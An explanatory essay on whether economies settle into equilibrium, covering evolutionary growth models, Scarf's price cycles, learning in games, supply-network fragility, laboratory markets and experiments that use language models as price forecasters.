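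When a better machine becomes available, firms replace their old ones, which creates orders, jobs and spending. When orders fall, workers lose their jobs and buy less. Machine makers then sell less and do less research, so productivity grows more slowly later. The same process produces both growth and recessions without an outside shock to the whole economy, although the results of each firm's research are partly random.

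Across 100 runs, the model reproduced many known patterns. Investment fluctuated more than output, consumption fluctuated less, and unemployment rose in recessions. Large booms and slumps were more common than a bell curve would imply. Firms differed greatly in size, productivity gaps between them persisted, and some invested almost nothing while others invested heavily.

The model matches the shape of these patterns better than their size. Its output typically strayed about 8 per cent from trend, compared with roughly 2 per cent in the post-war United States. Average growth was 2.5 per cent a period. Dosi and colleagues separated cycles from trend with settings that economists normally use for quarterly data, and if a period is a quarter, that growth rate is more than 10 per cent a year.

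They then varied taxes and unemployment benefits together.

| Tax rate | Benefit as a share of the wage | Average growth per period | Average unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.35% | 88.7% |
| 5% | 20% | 2.54% | 19.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 2.52% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 60% | 2.51% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 2.54% | 6.0% |
| 25% | 100% | 2.52% | 5.5% |

In Dosi and colleagues' model, growth almost stops without taxes and benefits. A small benefit restores it, and larger ones reduce unemployment without changing growth. Better research prospects raise growth to 3.2 per cent when benefits are in place, but without benefits growth is only 1.1 per cent, even if firms are also better at searching. Dosi and colleagues conclude that lasting growth needs support for both innovation and demand. The result hardly changed when they let wages fall as unemployment rose.

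Other experiments concerned competition. When no machine maker could have more than half the market, growth rose to 2.7 per cent, because more firms kept searching in different directions. Patents lowered growth, and it fell to 1.6 per cent when they also barred similar designs by rivals. Ruling out imitation made no difference to growth, which surprised the modellers.

Some of these results follow almost directly from the behavioural rules. Firms spend the same share of sales on research whatever the reward, so patents can obstruct innovation but never encourage it. In Romer's model, by contrast, patents make research worth paying for. Dosi and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that historical changes in patent law had no visible effect on research spending. The size of the workforce is also fixed, so an unemployment benefit equal to the full wage discourages nobody from working. With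 no benefit, the unemployed have no income or savings and buy nothing, which helps explain an unemployment rate that even the modellers call "utterly unrealistic".

The model's mechanism is more useful than its numbers. If slumps cut research, they can do lasting damage to productivity, and policies that prevent slumps can raise later output. Dosi and Roventini (2017), in *Micro and macro policies in the Keynes+Schumpeter evolutionary models*, again find that the two kinds of policy reinforce each other, in a family of models that also produce major crises.

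### What equilibrium models can match

Nelson and Winter showed that an economy without equilibrium or a production function could produce the familiar growth statistics. But Windrum points out that conventional growth models reproduce the same statistics equally well. Silverberg and Verspagen add that a production function for the whole economy can fit the data closely even when its firms are too varied for such a function to exist. Fitting the growth statistics is therefore weak evidence for either theory.

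Nelson sees the advantage of evolutionary theory in explaining what happens among individual firms, rather than in economy-wide totals. Firms in the same industry differ persistently in productivity and profit, and better techniques spread slowly. A model with identical firms cannot explain this, but equilibrium models don't have to assume that firms are identical. In 2004, Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum published an equilibrium model of innovation in which firm sizes are highly unequal.

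Equilibrium modellers have also begun to model innovation and the business cycle together. Dosi and colleagues wrote in 2010 that DSGE models contained hardly any Schumpeterian innovation. By 2017, Mahroug and Paquet were building it into a DSGE model in *Schumpeterian Endogenous Growth & Business Cycles*. Equilibrium theory also allows for path dependence. Arthur called the 1983 set-up a "well-defined, neoclassical model of choice", and the path taken by Solow's economy with two stable paths also depends on where it starts.

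Equilibrium models cannot easily accommodate firms that are systematically wrong. In Aghion and Howitt's model, a monopolist goes bankrupt through bad luck, whereas in Nelson and Winter's, a firm may fail because it stuck to a poor routine when better ones were available. Both models could produce the same distribution of firm sizes, so telling them apart would require evidence on what firms expected and on whether their research spending responds to changes in the likely reward.

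Reproducing known patterns is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, because modellers can adjust their rules until the results look right. Dosi and colleagues tried to match many patterns at once, a harder test than Nelson and Winter's, but they knew those patterns beforehand and had about 25 settings to choose. Windrum notes that two families of evolutionary models with quite different rules for learning both reproduced the way some countries lead in technology and others catch up, so matching that pattern cannot show which rules are right.

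Evolutionary economists have one good example of a prediction that came before most of the evidence, though it concerns industries rather than whole economies. In the 1970s William Abernathy and James Utterback, who had studied car making, argued that a young industry has many small firms and that most disappear after one product design becomes dominant. Nelson reports that little data supported this at the time and that later studies found the pattern in a wide range of industries. Steven Klepper then derived the same pattern from a different mechanism, in which larger firms invest more in cheaper production methods because they can apply them to more output.

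## Theory and simulation on whether complex economies settle

Adaptive modellers claim that a large economy seldom settles into equilibrium. They argue that prices may not move towards an equilibrium even if one exists, that people may be unable to work out what it is, and that links between firms can turn small disturbances into large ones. Economists, computer scientists and physicists have proved that each of these can happen in a model. Most objections concern whether they are typical of real economies, which is much harder to show.

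### Prices that circle for ever

In the modern version of Walras's groping process, the price of each good rises at a rate equal to its excess demand, the amount people want to buy minus the amount on offer. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) describes a small economy in which this process never reaches equilibrium.

Suppose three people trade three goods. Anna has a kilo of apples and wants equal amounts of apples and bread. Ben has a kilo of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese. Clara has a kilo of cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and apples. The only equilibrium is when all three prices are the same. Everyone then sells half a kilo and buys half a kilo, and every market clears.

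Now suppose that apples cost 1.20 a kilo and the other two goods cost 1. Anna is richer than before and wants 0.55 kilos of bread, so bread runs short. Clara can afford only 0.45 kilos each of cheese and apples, so some cheese is left over. The price of bread rises and the price of cheese falls. As bread gets more expensive, Anna must sell more apples to pay for it, which lowers the price of apples. The high price then moves from apples to bread, then to cheese, and then back to apples.

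Scarf's proof that this never ends is short. The sum of the squares of the three prices stays constant, because the total value of what people want to buy always equals the value of what they have to sell. The product of the prices also stays constant, because their proportional rates of change add up to

(1/p₂ − 1/p₁) + (1/p₃ − 1/p₂) + (1/p₁ − 1/p₃) = 0.

For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal. If the prices start unequal, their product is smaller and does not change, so they can never become equal.

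Scarf also found unstable examples without the special assumption that people want goods in rigid proportions, and he thought instability was probably quite common. He noted that groping was known to reach equilibrium if there are only two goods, or if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one increases demand for every other. Masayoshi Hirota later studied economies like Scarf's, with three goods and three consumers, and found that groping succeeds in more than 80 per cent of the possible cases.

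In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that economists could not rule out such examples by assuming that people are rational. Even if every individual has sensible preferences, excess demand in a whole market can have almost any shape, as long as there are at least as many people as goods. The only restrictions are that it must have no jumps, depend only on relative prices, and have a total value of zero across all goods. There may therefore be several equilibria, and groping may lead to none of them. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in real markets.

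Another objection is that no real market adjusts prices in this way. Scarf suggested that the price rule might be wrong, and Gintis (2007) replaced it in *The Dynamics of General Equilibrium*. His simulation of Scarf's economy has 1,000 traders of each type, each with a private valuation of the goods. When two traders meet, they exchange goods if both gain by their own valuations. From time to time, a less successful trader copies the valuations of a more successful one, and a few valuations change at random. The average price of one good began at 40 times its equilibrium value, yet prices soon converged.

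Gintis then made some traders use a single public price that followed Scarf's rule. When 10 per cent of them did so, prices were unstable at first but eventually settled. With 40 per cent, prices repeatedly shot up to many times their equilibrium values. Gintis argues that this happens because a public price makes everyone react in the same way at the same time, whereas private valuations spread the reactions out. This might also explain why prices circled in the laboratory version of Scarf's economy reported in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), where all the traders could see the same offers. In *Stochastic stability in the Scarf economy*, Mandel and Gintis (2014) later proved that equilibrium is the only stochastically stable state for a class of private-price rules. When random errors are rare enough, the economy spends nearly all its time in that state.

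Gintis also simulated a larger economy with ten industries and 5,000 people, and concluded that imitation makes markets reasonably stable in general. Bilancini and Petri (2008), in *A Comment On Gintis's "The Dynamics of General Equilibrium"*, object that the "capital" in that model never wears out and no firm produces it, so it is really land. In an economy with machines, firms keep building and scrapping them while prices adjust. The equilibrium depends on the stock of machines, so it moves during the adjustment, and the economy cannot converge on the equilibrium it had at the start. Bilancini and Petri leave open whether such an economy is stable, arguing that this depends on how firms decide to invest, which economists disagree about.

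### Equilibria that are hard to find

People might work out the equilibrium for themselves instead of groping for it, and computer scientists have studied how difficult this is. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and moves has an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding one is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but the standard way to find it is to follow a path whose length may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Other researchers extended the result to two-player games and to markets in which people want goods in fixed proportions, as in Scarf's. If a computer cannot find the equilibrium prices in a reasonable time, it is hard to see how a market could reach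 them.

These results cover worst cases, though. Fast methods exist for markets in which all goods are gross substitutes, and economists routinely solve equilibrium models of whole countries for policy work. This works partly because they choose convenient formulas for demand and production, so their success does not show that real markets are easy to solve.

Even when an economist can find the equilibrium, the people in the model may face a harder task. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, makes this argument about models whose households differ in income and wealth. In a model with a single household, the wage depends on the total capital stock and productivity, so someone who understands the economy can forecast wages by forecasting those two numbers. With many different households, the wage also depends on how wealth is distributed, because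 richer people may choose to work less. A household with rational expectations must then forecast the entire distribution of income and wealth, which requires knowing how every other household will save.

A computer might need 100,000 numbers to approximate this distribution. Mathematicians nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation", and economists struggle to solve it even with powerful computers. Moll gives the example of someone considering a mortgage. To forecast interest rates, they would have to predict who will own which assets across the United States, or even the whole world, and presumably nobody does this.

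Rational expectations became popular partly because they made models easier to use. John Muth introduced the idea in 1961 with a version of the cobweb market, where the rational forecast of the price follows directly from supply and demand, so the economist does not need to measure what farmers expect. Moll points out that the assumption makes models with many different households harder to use. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found a shortcut in which households track only a summary such as average wealth, which gave almost perfect forecasts in their model. Moll doubts that people forecast interest rates even in this simpler way.

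Moll would let people forecast prices directly, for example by learning from past prices, and would use surveys to check how they do it. This is a much smaller change than most agent-based modellers want, since people would still make the best choices given their forecasts and markets would still clear, as in the equilibrium approach. It also leaves open whether the economy settles. The cobweb farmers who averaged the last price with their own previous forecast never calculated the equilibrium, but they reached it within a few seasons. Economists who study learning have shown that people can acquire rational expectations gradually in this way if their surroundings stay the same for long enough. Bouchaud asks how long this takes, and whether people ever have enough time in an economy that keeps changing.

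### Learning that never converges

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) examined whether learning usually leads to equilibrium in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*. They looked for cycles in the players' best replies. Matching pennies has such a cycle. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If both show heads, the second player should switch to tails. The first should then switch to tails too, the second should switch back to heads, and so on.

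Such cycles are rare in small games. If each player has two moves, only two of the 16 possible patterns of best replies contain a cycle, so one game in eight has one when payoffs are random and unrelated. With 30 moves each, 84 per cent of games have at least one cycle, and in 36 per cent the best replies always lead to a cycle.

Competition makes cycles more common. When two players have ten moves each and their payoffs have a correlation of −0.7, so that what helps one usually hurts the other, 97.3 per cent of games have cycles. When the correlation is strongly positive, cycles remain uncommon even in large games.

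Pangallo and colleagues simulated six ways of learning that are more realistic than simply replying to an opponent's last move. One kind of player repeats moves that have worked well, another keeps a record of the opponent's past moves, and a third tries to anticipate what the opponent will do next. They generated 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player and ran each from 100 different starting points. The share of best replies caught in cycles explained more than three-quarters of the variation in how often each method failed to converge. However, some players failed to settle in games without cycles, and others settled in games with cycles, often by mixing their moves at random.

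An economy has many more participants than a two-player game. In a model that Bouchaud helped to develop, many players each choose between two options, and each gains by matching some of the others and differing from the rest. Under fixed rules, the players either get stuck with a poor outcome or never settle. When any two players affect each other in the same way, the number of possible resting points grows exponentially with the number of players. When one player gains by matching another who gains by differing, play can become chaotic or nearly cyclical. Players learn better if they remember past rewards for a long time, and overreacting to recent rewards leads to cycles or chaos.

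Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that real games may not resemble random ones. They compare their work with that of the ecologist Robert May, who showed in 1972 that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they are presumably not typical of random ones, and ecologists still study why. Real economic games may also differ from random ones. Both sides usually gain from a trade, which makes their payoffs positively related. Several of the kinds of game that economists study most have no best-reply cycles, including many models in which firms with similar products compete on price. Institutions that produced constant turmoil may also have disappeared or been reformed. The simulations therefore show that equilibrium in large competitive games can't be assumed without a specific reason, but they don't settle whether real markets have such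 a reason.

### Slow recovery and large fluctuations

An economy can also return to equilibrium so slowly that new shocks keep pushing it away. Bouchaud uses a simple equation to explain this:

dx/dt = −kx + noise.

Here x is the gap between output and its equilibrium level, and k measures how strongly the economy is pulled back. Without noise, the gap shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size in a time of 1/k, called the recovery time. Each year, the noise adds σ² to the variance of the gap, while the pull towards equilibrium removes 2k times the variance. The two balance when the variance equals σ²/(2k). Halving k therefore doubles both the variance and the recovery time.

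The table shows this for noise with σ = 2, where x is in per cent of output and time is in years.

| k | Recovery time | Variance | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 8 | 2.8% |
| 0.125 | 8 years | 16 | 4.0% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 40 | 6.3% |

The shocks are the same in every row. An economy can fluctuate more because the shocks are larger or because it recovers more slowly. The size of the fluctuations is not enough to identify the cause, but recovery times can help. The noise in the equation also comes from outside, so an equilibrium theorist could accept all of this and argue that k is large.

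### Supply networks on the edge

In a network of firms, k depends on how the firms affect one another. May's argument about ecosystems gives the simplest example. Suppose that each species, left alone, returns to its normal numbers at a rate of 1, and that every pair of species has random effects on each other, some helpful and some harmful, with a typical strength of s. Random-matrix theory shows that the slowest recovery rate in a system of N species is about 1 − s√N. If s stays at 0.05, this rate falls from 0.5 with 100 species to 0.25 with 225 and zero with 400, at which point the system as a whole no longer recovers.

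José Moran and Bouchaud applied similar mathematics to firms that buy inputs from one another. The standard equilibrium model of such a network uses the Cobb-Douglas function, so firms can always replace some of a scarce input with more of another. An equilibrium then exists for any network. The firms' separate shocks also largely cancel out. If a million equal firms each have independent fluctuations of 10 per cent, their total output fluctuates by only 0.01 per cent. Equilibrium theorists can explain larger fluctuations by noting that a few firms are huge or supply nearly everyone else, so their shocks do not cancel out.

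When inputs are hard to replace, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes half a tonne of steel. To deliver one tonne of steel to customers, the industries must make 1.33 tonnes, because they use up the other 0.33 tonnes themselves. If each industry instead needed 1.1 tonnes of the other's product per tonne of output, making a tonne of steel would indirectly use up 1.21 tonnes of steel, and the industries could not supply anyone. In a large network of firms with such requirements, there may be no set of prices and quantities at which every firm survives.

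Moran and Bouchaud found that a supply network is more likely to have no equilibrium as it grows, as its firms become more varied, and as inputs become harder to replace. Near the point at which equilibrium disappears, the failure of one small firm can bring down many others. But real supply networks are not random, because firms choose their suppliers, and those with requirements that cannot be met close or find another method. May's critics could make the same point about ecosystems, where species that cannot coexist have already died out.

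### Cycles and chaos among firms

A network of firms may fail to settle even if it has an equilibrium. Théo Dessertaine and three colleagues, including Bouchaud, modeled firms that follow plausible rules. Firms change their prices when supply and demand differ, and change their production when its profitability changes. They can use only inputs that other firms have already made, and unsold goods may spoil.

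The economy's behavior depends mainly on how strongly firms react and how quickly goods perish. It may collapse, move to equilibrium (sometimes very slowly), or fluctuate forever, either in regular cycles or chaotically. The same equilibrium exists in every case, so an economist who solved only for the equilibrium would not foresee the fluctuations.

Chaos means that the economy follows fixed rules, which limit what can happen, but tiny differences in its starting point soon become large. Farmer's model of bank borrowing is an example. It has just two investors, a bank that borrows and a fund that does not. The fund buys when an asset looks cheap, which steadies the price. The bank follows international rules that allow it to borrow more when prices have recently been calm.

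A falling price forces the bank to sell. Suppose it holds assets worth 100 and owes 90, so its assets are ten times its capital of 10. If prices fall by 2 per cent, its assets are worth 98 and its capital is 8, so the ratio rises above 12. To get back to ten, it must sell assets worth 18. These sales push the price down further, and the greater volatility lowers the amount the bank may borrow.

When the bank is small compared with the fund, the price settles at the asset's underlying value. If the bank is large enough, prices climb slowly for years and then crash, even without any outside shocks. The cycle lasts about ten years if the bank judges risk from the past two years of prices, a common practice in the industry. Its length and height vary irregularly but stay within limits. Full-sized cycles appear suddenly as the bank grows, so a slightly bigger bank can destabilise a market that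 has shown no sign of trouble. In Farmer's model, supply equals demand at every step, so market clearing alone does not prevent chaos.

Both models' results depend on the behavioural rules they assume. Farmer's bank never learns that calm periods end in crashes, and Dessertaine's firms do not anticipate the cycles they create. People who foresaw the cycle might trade against it and weaken it. The modellers reply that a chaotic pattern is hard to predict, and that a regulated bank may have to sell even if it sees the crash coming.

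### Switching suppliers

Firms also change suppliers. Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar proved that in an economy with Cobb-Douglas production and constant returns to scale, firms looking for cheaper suppliers eventually reach a single best network. Célian Colon and Bouchaud later found that this result fails if firms can replace only a limited number of suppliers at once, if returns to scale are not constant, or if firms see only part of the network.

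The number of networks the firms might end up in then grows exponentially with the number of firms. If it doubled with every ten firms, for instance, 100 firms would have about a thousand possible networks and 1,000 firms would have more than 10³⁰. The network they reach can depend on details such as the order in which they review their suppliers. One bankruptcy may then set off another wave of switching.

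Here, firms may eventually stop switching suppliers, whereas the cycles in Dessertaine's model never end. Path dependence makes forecasting difficult, but it matters less if most of the possible networks perform about equally well. Two countries could have completely different patterns of suppliers and still produce almost the same output per person, so the number of possible end states alone doesn't show that it matters which one an economy reaches.

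### How cost-cutting erodes safety margins

May's argument and the supply models raise the question of why an economy would be close to the point of instability rather than far from it. Bouchaud's answer is that competition pushes it there. David Martin, Bouchaud and two colleagues modelled firms that cannot replace one input with another but hold stocks in case a delivery fails. Shortages stay local if the stocks are large enough for the shocks that firms face. If stocks fall below a critical level, one firm's shortage stops production at its customers and then at their customers, and crises spread through the whole system.

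Stocks cost money to store, and crises are very rare while stocks are somewhat above the critical level. Each firm is therefore tempted to hold less, which saves it money but leaves its customers to bear part of the cost if it later fails to deliver. After many such decisions, stocks are close to the critical level, and a small shock can spread widely through the network.

The arithmetic resembles that of an epidemic. Suppose each firm that stops production causes an average of R others to stop. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) stoppages, including the first. The total is two when R is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Most failures still cause little trouble, but a few spread very far. Bouchaud reports an estimate of about 0.9 for price rises, where one firm's increase leads its customers to raise their own prices. If that is right, prices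 are quite close to the critical point of R = 1, but we can't infer from this how close production is.

Martin and colleagues found that if firms have enough alternative suppliers, the fragile range of stocks can disappear. After a crisis, firms may hold larger stocks, and regulators may require banks to hold more capital, so institutions can make the economy more stable or less stable. Bouchaud expects safety margins to shrink again in calm periods, which seems plausible, but the balance between the two effects probably differs between industries.

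Bouchaud accepts that these models are simple and have no "smoking gun", but they do suggest some tests. Economies near a critical point should have many small disturbances, a few enormous ones, and effects that last a long time. Chaotic economies far from such a point need not show this pattern. Finding this pattern would support the argument about safety margins, although a few very large firms could also produce enormous disturbances in an equilibrium model. Bouchaud thinks defenders of equilibrium should carry the burden of proof, a view that depends on instability being typical of large interacting systems. But instability is typical only within the sets of random games and networks that the modellers chose, and nobody has shown that real economies belong to those sets.

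### Chaos inside an equilibrium

Equilibrium theorists have studied the related question of whether an economy that is always in equilibrium also approaches a steady path. Their main results are the turnpike theorems, named after American toll roads. On a long journey, it is usually quickest to drive to the toll road, stay on it for most of the way and leave it near the end. Similarly, the best plan for a long-lived economy is to move towards the most suitable mix of capital goods and stay close to it. By the 1970s several economists had proved that if people are patient enough, such an economy approaches the same steady state whatever capital it starts with.

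If people are too impatient, an economy may never settle. In 1986 Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio proved that almost any smooth rule linking this period's capital to the next period's can be the best plan in some economy with ordinary preferences and technology, if people are impatient enough. The rule can be chaotic even though people have perfect foresight and every market clears. For example, suppose that x is capital as a share of its maximum and next period's value is 4x(1 − x). If x starts at 0.300, it is 0.45 after eight periods, but if it starts at 0.301, it is 0.72.

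The necessary impatience can be extreme. Economists later proved that in a model with one capital stock, the best plan can repeat every three periods only if people value the next period at less than about 38 per cent of the present one. For people who discount the future by 4 per cent a year, a period would have to last about 24 years. Some models with more than one industry produce chaos even when people are much more patient, so impatience is not the whole explanation. Most of the equilibrium models that economists use for growth do settle, but because some do not, irregular fluctuations alone cannot show that an economy is out of equilibrium.

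### What instability implies for trend growth

Scarf's model and Bouchaud's models of supply networks do not include invention, so they have no long-run growth rate to forecast. An economy might fluctuate for ever around a trend that depends entirely on technology. Suppose output swings between 5 per cent above and 5 per cent below a trend that rises by 2 per cent a year. Average growth measured from a peak to a trough is one percentage point below the trend over ten years, but only 0.2 points below over fifty.

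The effect is larger if the economy never makes up its losses and every shock is permanent (k = 0 in the noise equation). With the same noise as in the table, output would typically be about 14 per cent away from its trend after fifty years. But growth of 2 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent makes output 64 per cent higher over the same period, so uncertainty about technical progress would still matter more than uncertainty about recovery.

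Instability affects trend growth if it changes how much people invent. In Romer's model, where the growth of ideas is proportional to research, a slump that cut research by 10 per cent for three years would reduce growth from 2 to 1.8 per cent during those years and leave output permanently about 0.6 per cent lower. One such slump every ten years would lower average growth by 0.06 percentage points, or less if research rose above normal during booms. In Jones's model the economy would slowly catch up, though with the numbers used earlier, half the loss would remain after 70 years. Dosi and colleagues found a far larger effect, but only in a simulated economy without unemployment benefits, where most people had no work.

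Chance events can also matter if they lead an economy to adopt a technology that is easier or harder to improve. A supply network that is 10 per cent less efficient than the best one causes a one-time loss of output, but a technology that is hard to improve lowers growth for as long as people use it. The models of supplier switching do not cover this case, because firms' productivity in them does not depend on what the firms have learned.

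Growth may in turn affect stability. Bouchaud notes that in the model of large supply networks, each additional firm makes the economy less stable unless productivity rises fast enough to compensate. If that is true of real economies, a country that kept adding firms and specialised products while its productivity stagnated would have larger fluctuations as well as slow growth.

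## What laboratory markets show

It is hard to tell whether a real market has reached equilibrium, because nobody knows what the equilibrium price is. In a laboratory, the economist decides what a good is worth to each buyer and what it costs each seller, and so can calculate the equilibrium price before trading starts. Some laboratory markets reach that price within minutes, though others never do.

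### One good, many traders

Vernon Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) reported ten experiments, most of them with students in class. In the first, 11 buyers each held a card showing the most they could pay, and 11 sellers each held a card showing the least they could accept. Both sets of limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25. Anyone could call out a price and anyone on the other side could accept it, an arrangement called a double auction. After a few minutes the market closed, then reopened with the same cards.

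Supply and demand crossed at $2.00. The average price rose from $1.80 in the first round to $2.03 in the fifth, while the typical gap between a trade's price and $2.00 fell from 11.8 to 3.5 per cent of $2.00. The traders knew only their own cards and the prices they heard, and had no money at stake. In eight of the ten experiments, prices showed the same strong tendency to move towards the level where supply and demand crossed, and teachers in many countries have since reproduced the result.

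In one of the two exceptions, every seller had the same minimum of $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price, so selling at that price earned them nothing. They held out for about 20 cents more. When Smith later paid real money, including five cents for each trade, every sale in the third round was at $3.10. In the other, only sellers could name prices. Buyers who had overpaid in the first round then refused high offers, and the price stayed below equilibrium.

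Prices also strayed from equilibrium when conditions changed. A class of graduate students had come within 1 per cent of equilibrium when Smith raised demand, and the price then overshot its new equilibrium by 7 per cent on average before falling back. Market power can keep prices away from equilibrium for longer. In *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, market power consistently moved prices off equilibrium, whereas telling traders everyone's values and costs did not.

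### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked how much of Smith's result depended on the traders' intelligence. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012) describes their method. Gode and Sunder compared business students with 12 simulated traders who named random prices between 1 and 200, in five markets with different supply and demand. Some of the simulated traders could make losses, but others could not, so a buyer who valued the good at 120 never bid above 120.

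Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. Traders that bid at random achieved about 90 per cent when they could make losses and close to 99 per cent when they could not, about the same as the students. Buyers who value the good most can make the highest bids, so they usually end up with it even when they bid at random. Gode and Sunder concluded that the rules of the market accounted for most of the efficiency.

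Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. They found that the random traders' prices never settled. The typical spread of prices within a round was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. They also object to counting the ban on losses as a market rule. An exchange can stop buyers from spending money they don't have, but it cannot know what a good is worth to them, so traders must refuse bad deals themselves.

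A little learning closed the gap. In a model that Gjerstad helped to develop, traders use past bids and offers to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then choose the one with the highest expected profit. With these traders, the spread fell to 1.74. Random traders can therefore capture most of the gains from trade if they refuse losses, but a stable price takes some learning. Sunder's *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) likewise distinguishes market outcomes that hardly depend on traders' intelligence from those that do.

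### Scarf's economy with real traders

All these markets had one good, but Scarf's economy has three, and in theory its prices circle without settling. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* tested this economy with real traders in a double auction. Prices circled in the direction the theory predicted, and they converged in versions of the economy where it predicted convergence.

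In *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, Goeree and Lindsay repeated the experiment with six groups of 15 people. Each group traded for 15 periods of four minutes. One of the three goods served as cash, and the equilibrium prices of the other two were 40 and 20. Prices circled in all six groups with no clear sign of settling. *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments* (Gillen, Hirota and colleagues, 2018) even reports prices that spiral outwards.

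Goeree and Lindsay gave another six groups the same goods and preferences but changed the trading rules. Each person listed how much they would buy at each of a range of prices, and a computer found the prices that cleared all the markets together. Average prices were 40.6 and 22.2, and the cycles disappeared. The instability therefore came from the combination of Scarf's preferences and the double auction. No country collects such lists for all its goods, so this remedy would be harder to apply in an economy than in a laboratory.

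### Bubbles and the beer game

The buyers in Smith's early experiments could not resell what they bought. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let small groups trade an asset that lasted for many periods and paid a dividend in each. If such an asset pays 24 cents on average in each of 15 periods and is then worthless, it is worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents before the last dividend. Every trader has the information to work this out.

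Prices nevertheless rose well above this value and then crashed in 14 of the 22 markets. Ladley describes the usual pattern in such experiments as a hump, with prices too high early on and too low towards the end. A trader can know the true value and still pay more, expecting to resell at a higher price. Bubbles usually disappear when the same people return for a third session. Real asset markets keep attracting newcomers, so experience may do less to prevent bubbles there.

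The beer game, a classroom exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is difficult because orders take several weeks to arrive. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week for the rest of the game. That single change sets off large swings in orders and stocks, which get bigger further from the customer. John Sterman reported in 1989 that the costs of 11 teams averaged about ten times the lowest possible.

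Sterman found that players in the beer game paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. A wholesaler who is 12 cases short might order 12 extra, see no improvement, and order 12 more in each of the next three weeks. The wholesaler then receives 48 extra cases to fill a gap of 12. The game has no prices, so it shows that firms can produce a cycle without speculation. But real managers can telephone their suppliers, which the rules of the game normally forbid.

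### When forecasts move the price

Cars Hommes, an economist in Amsterdam, and his colleagues designed experiments in which people only forecast prices. In a 2009 version, six people forecast the next price 50 times and earned more the closer they came. A computer set the price from their average forecast. In one kind of market, high forecasts lowered the price, as in the cobweb model:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + a small random term.

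In the other, high forecasts raised the price, as when investors who expect a share to rise buy it:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + a small random term.

The equilibrium price is 60 in both markets. If all six participants forecast 70, the price in the first market is about 50.5 and they earn nothing. In the second market, the price is about 69.5 and each earns more than 99 per cent of the maximum. Participants in the second market therefore have almost no reason to change their forecasts, even though these are 10 above the equilibrium price.

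The equations alone do not make one market less stable than the other. The table shows what would happen if everyone used the same rule and there were no random term.

| Everyone's forecast | High forecasts lower the price | High forecasts raise the price |
|---|---|---|
| The last price | Price alternates around 60; the gap halves in 14 periods | Price drifts towards 60; the gap halves in 14 periods |
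| Halfway between the last price and their own last forecast | Almost exactly 60 by the second period | The gap halves in 29 periods |
| The last price plus the last change | The gap more than doubles each period | Price swings around 60, each cycle lasting 29 periods |

In the first market, trend-followers' forecasts soon fail, while in the second, forecasting a trend can keep it going for a long time. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that in the second market, where high forecasts raised the price, people added on average 0.67 of the last price change to their forecast. In the first, where high forecasts lowered the price, they added nothing. Prices in the first market typically settled within ten periods. In the second, prices in some groups were still swinging after 50 periods, and in others they stayed slightly above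 60. If everyone had added exactly 0.67 of the last change, the swings would have died out quickly, so trend-following must have been stronger than the average in some groups or at some moments.

In an earlier experiment, from 2008, participants had to forecast the price of an asset two periods ahead. The asset was worth 60, given its dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5 per cent. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the six groups produced a bubble. The highest price averaged about 13 times the asset's value across all six groups. Rational expectations allow a bubble here if the price's excess over 60 grows by 5 per cent a period, because the price gain then makes up for the low dividend. But four of the five bubbles grew significantly faster than that, and 69 per cent of the forecasters made systematic errors.

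### Language models as forecasters

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiment with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of people. In the market where high forecasts lowered the price, six copies of GPT-4 settled in 10 to 15 periods, and six copies of the older GPT-3.5 took about 25. In the market where high forecasts raised the price, GPT-4 settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 swung widely. Like people, both models followed trends only in the second market. One GPT-3.5 bubble burst after a copy lowered its forecast by 2.5 while writing that the price would rise further, so the turning point was probably random.

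The copies varied less than people do, and their behaviour depended on the set-up. GPT-4 did not settle in either market when it was given the full list of past prices but only its most recent answer and reasoning.

Saxena and colleagues ran the 2008 experiment on 15 models, each in a market with copies of itself. Five produced bubbles, one of them in only 40 per cent of its runs. Three stayed at or very near 60, and seven made errors without producing a bubble. Models of middling ability were the most prone to bubbles, because weaker ones did not extrapolate enough and the strongest calculated the asset's value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

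Mixed markets were much harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues ran the same mix of six different models 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles on their own, yet 52 per cent of the runs had a bubble, in some cases after 25 calm periods. Another 30 per cent stayed calm throughout.

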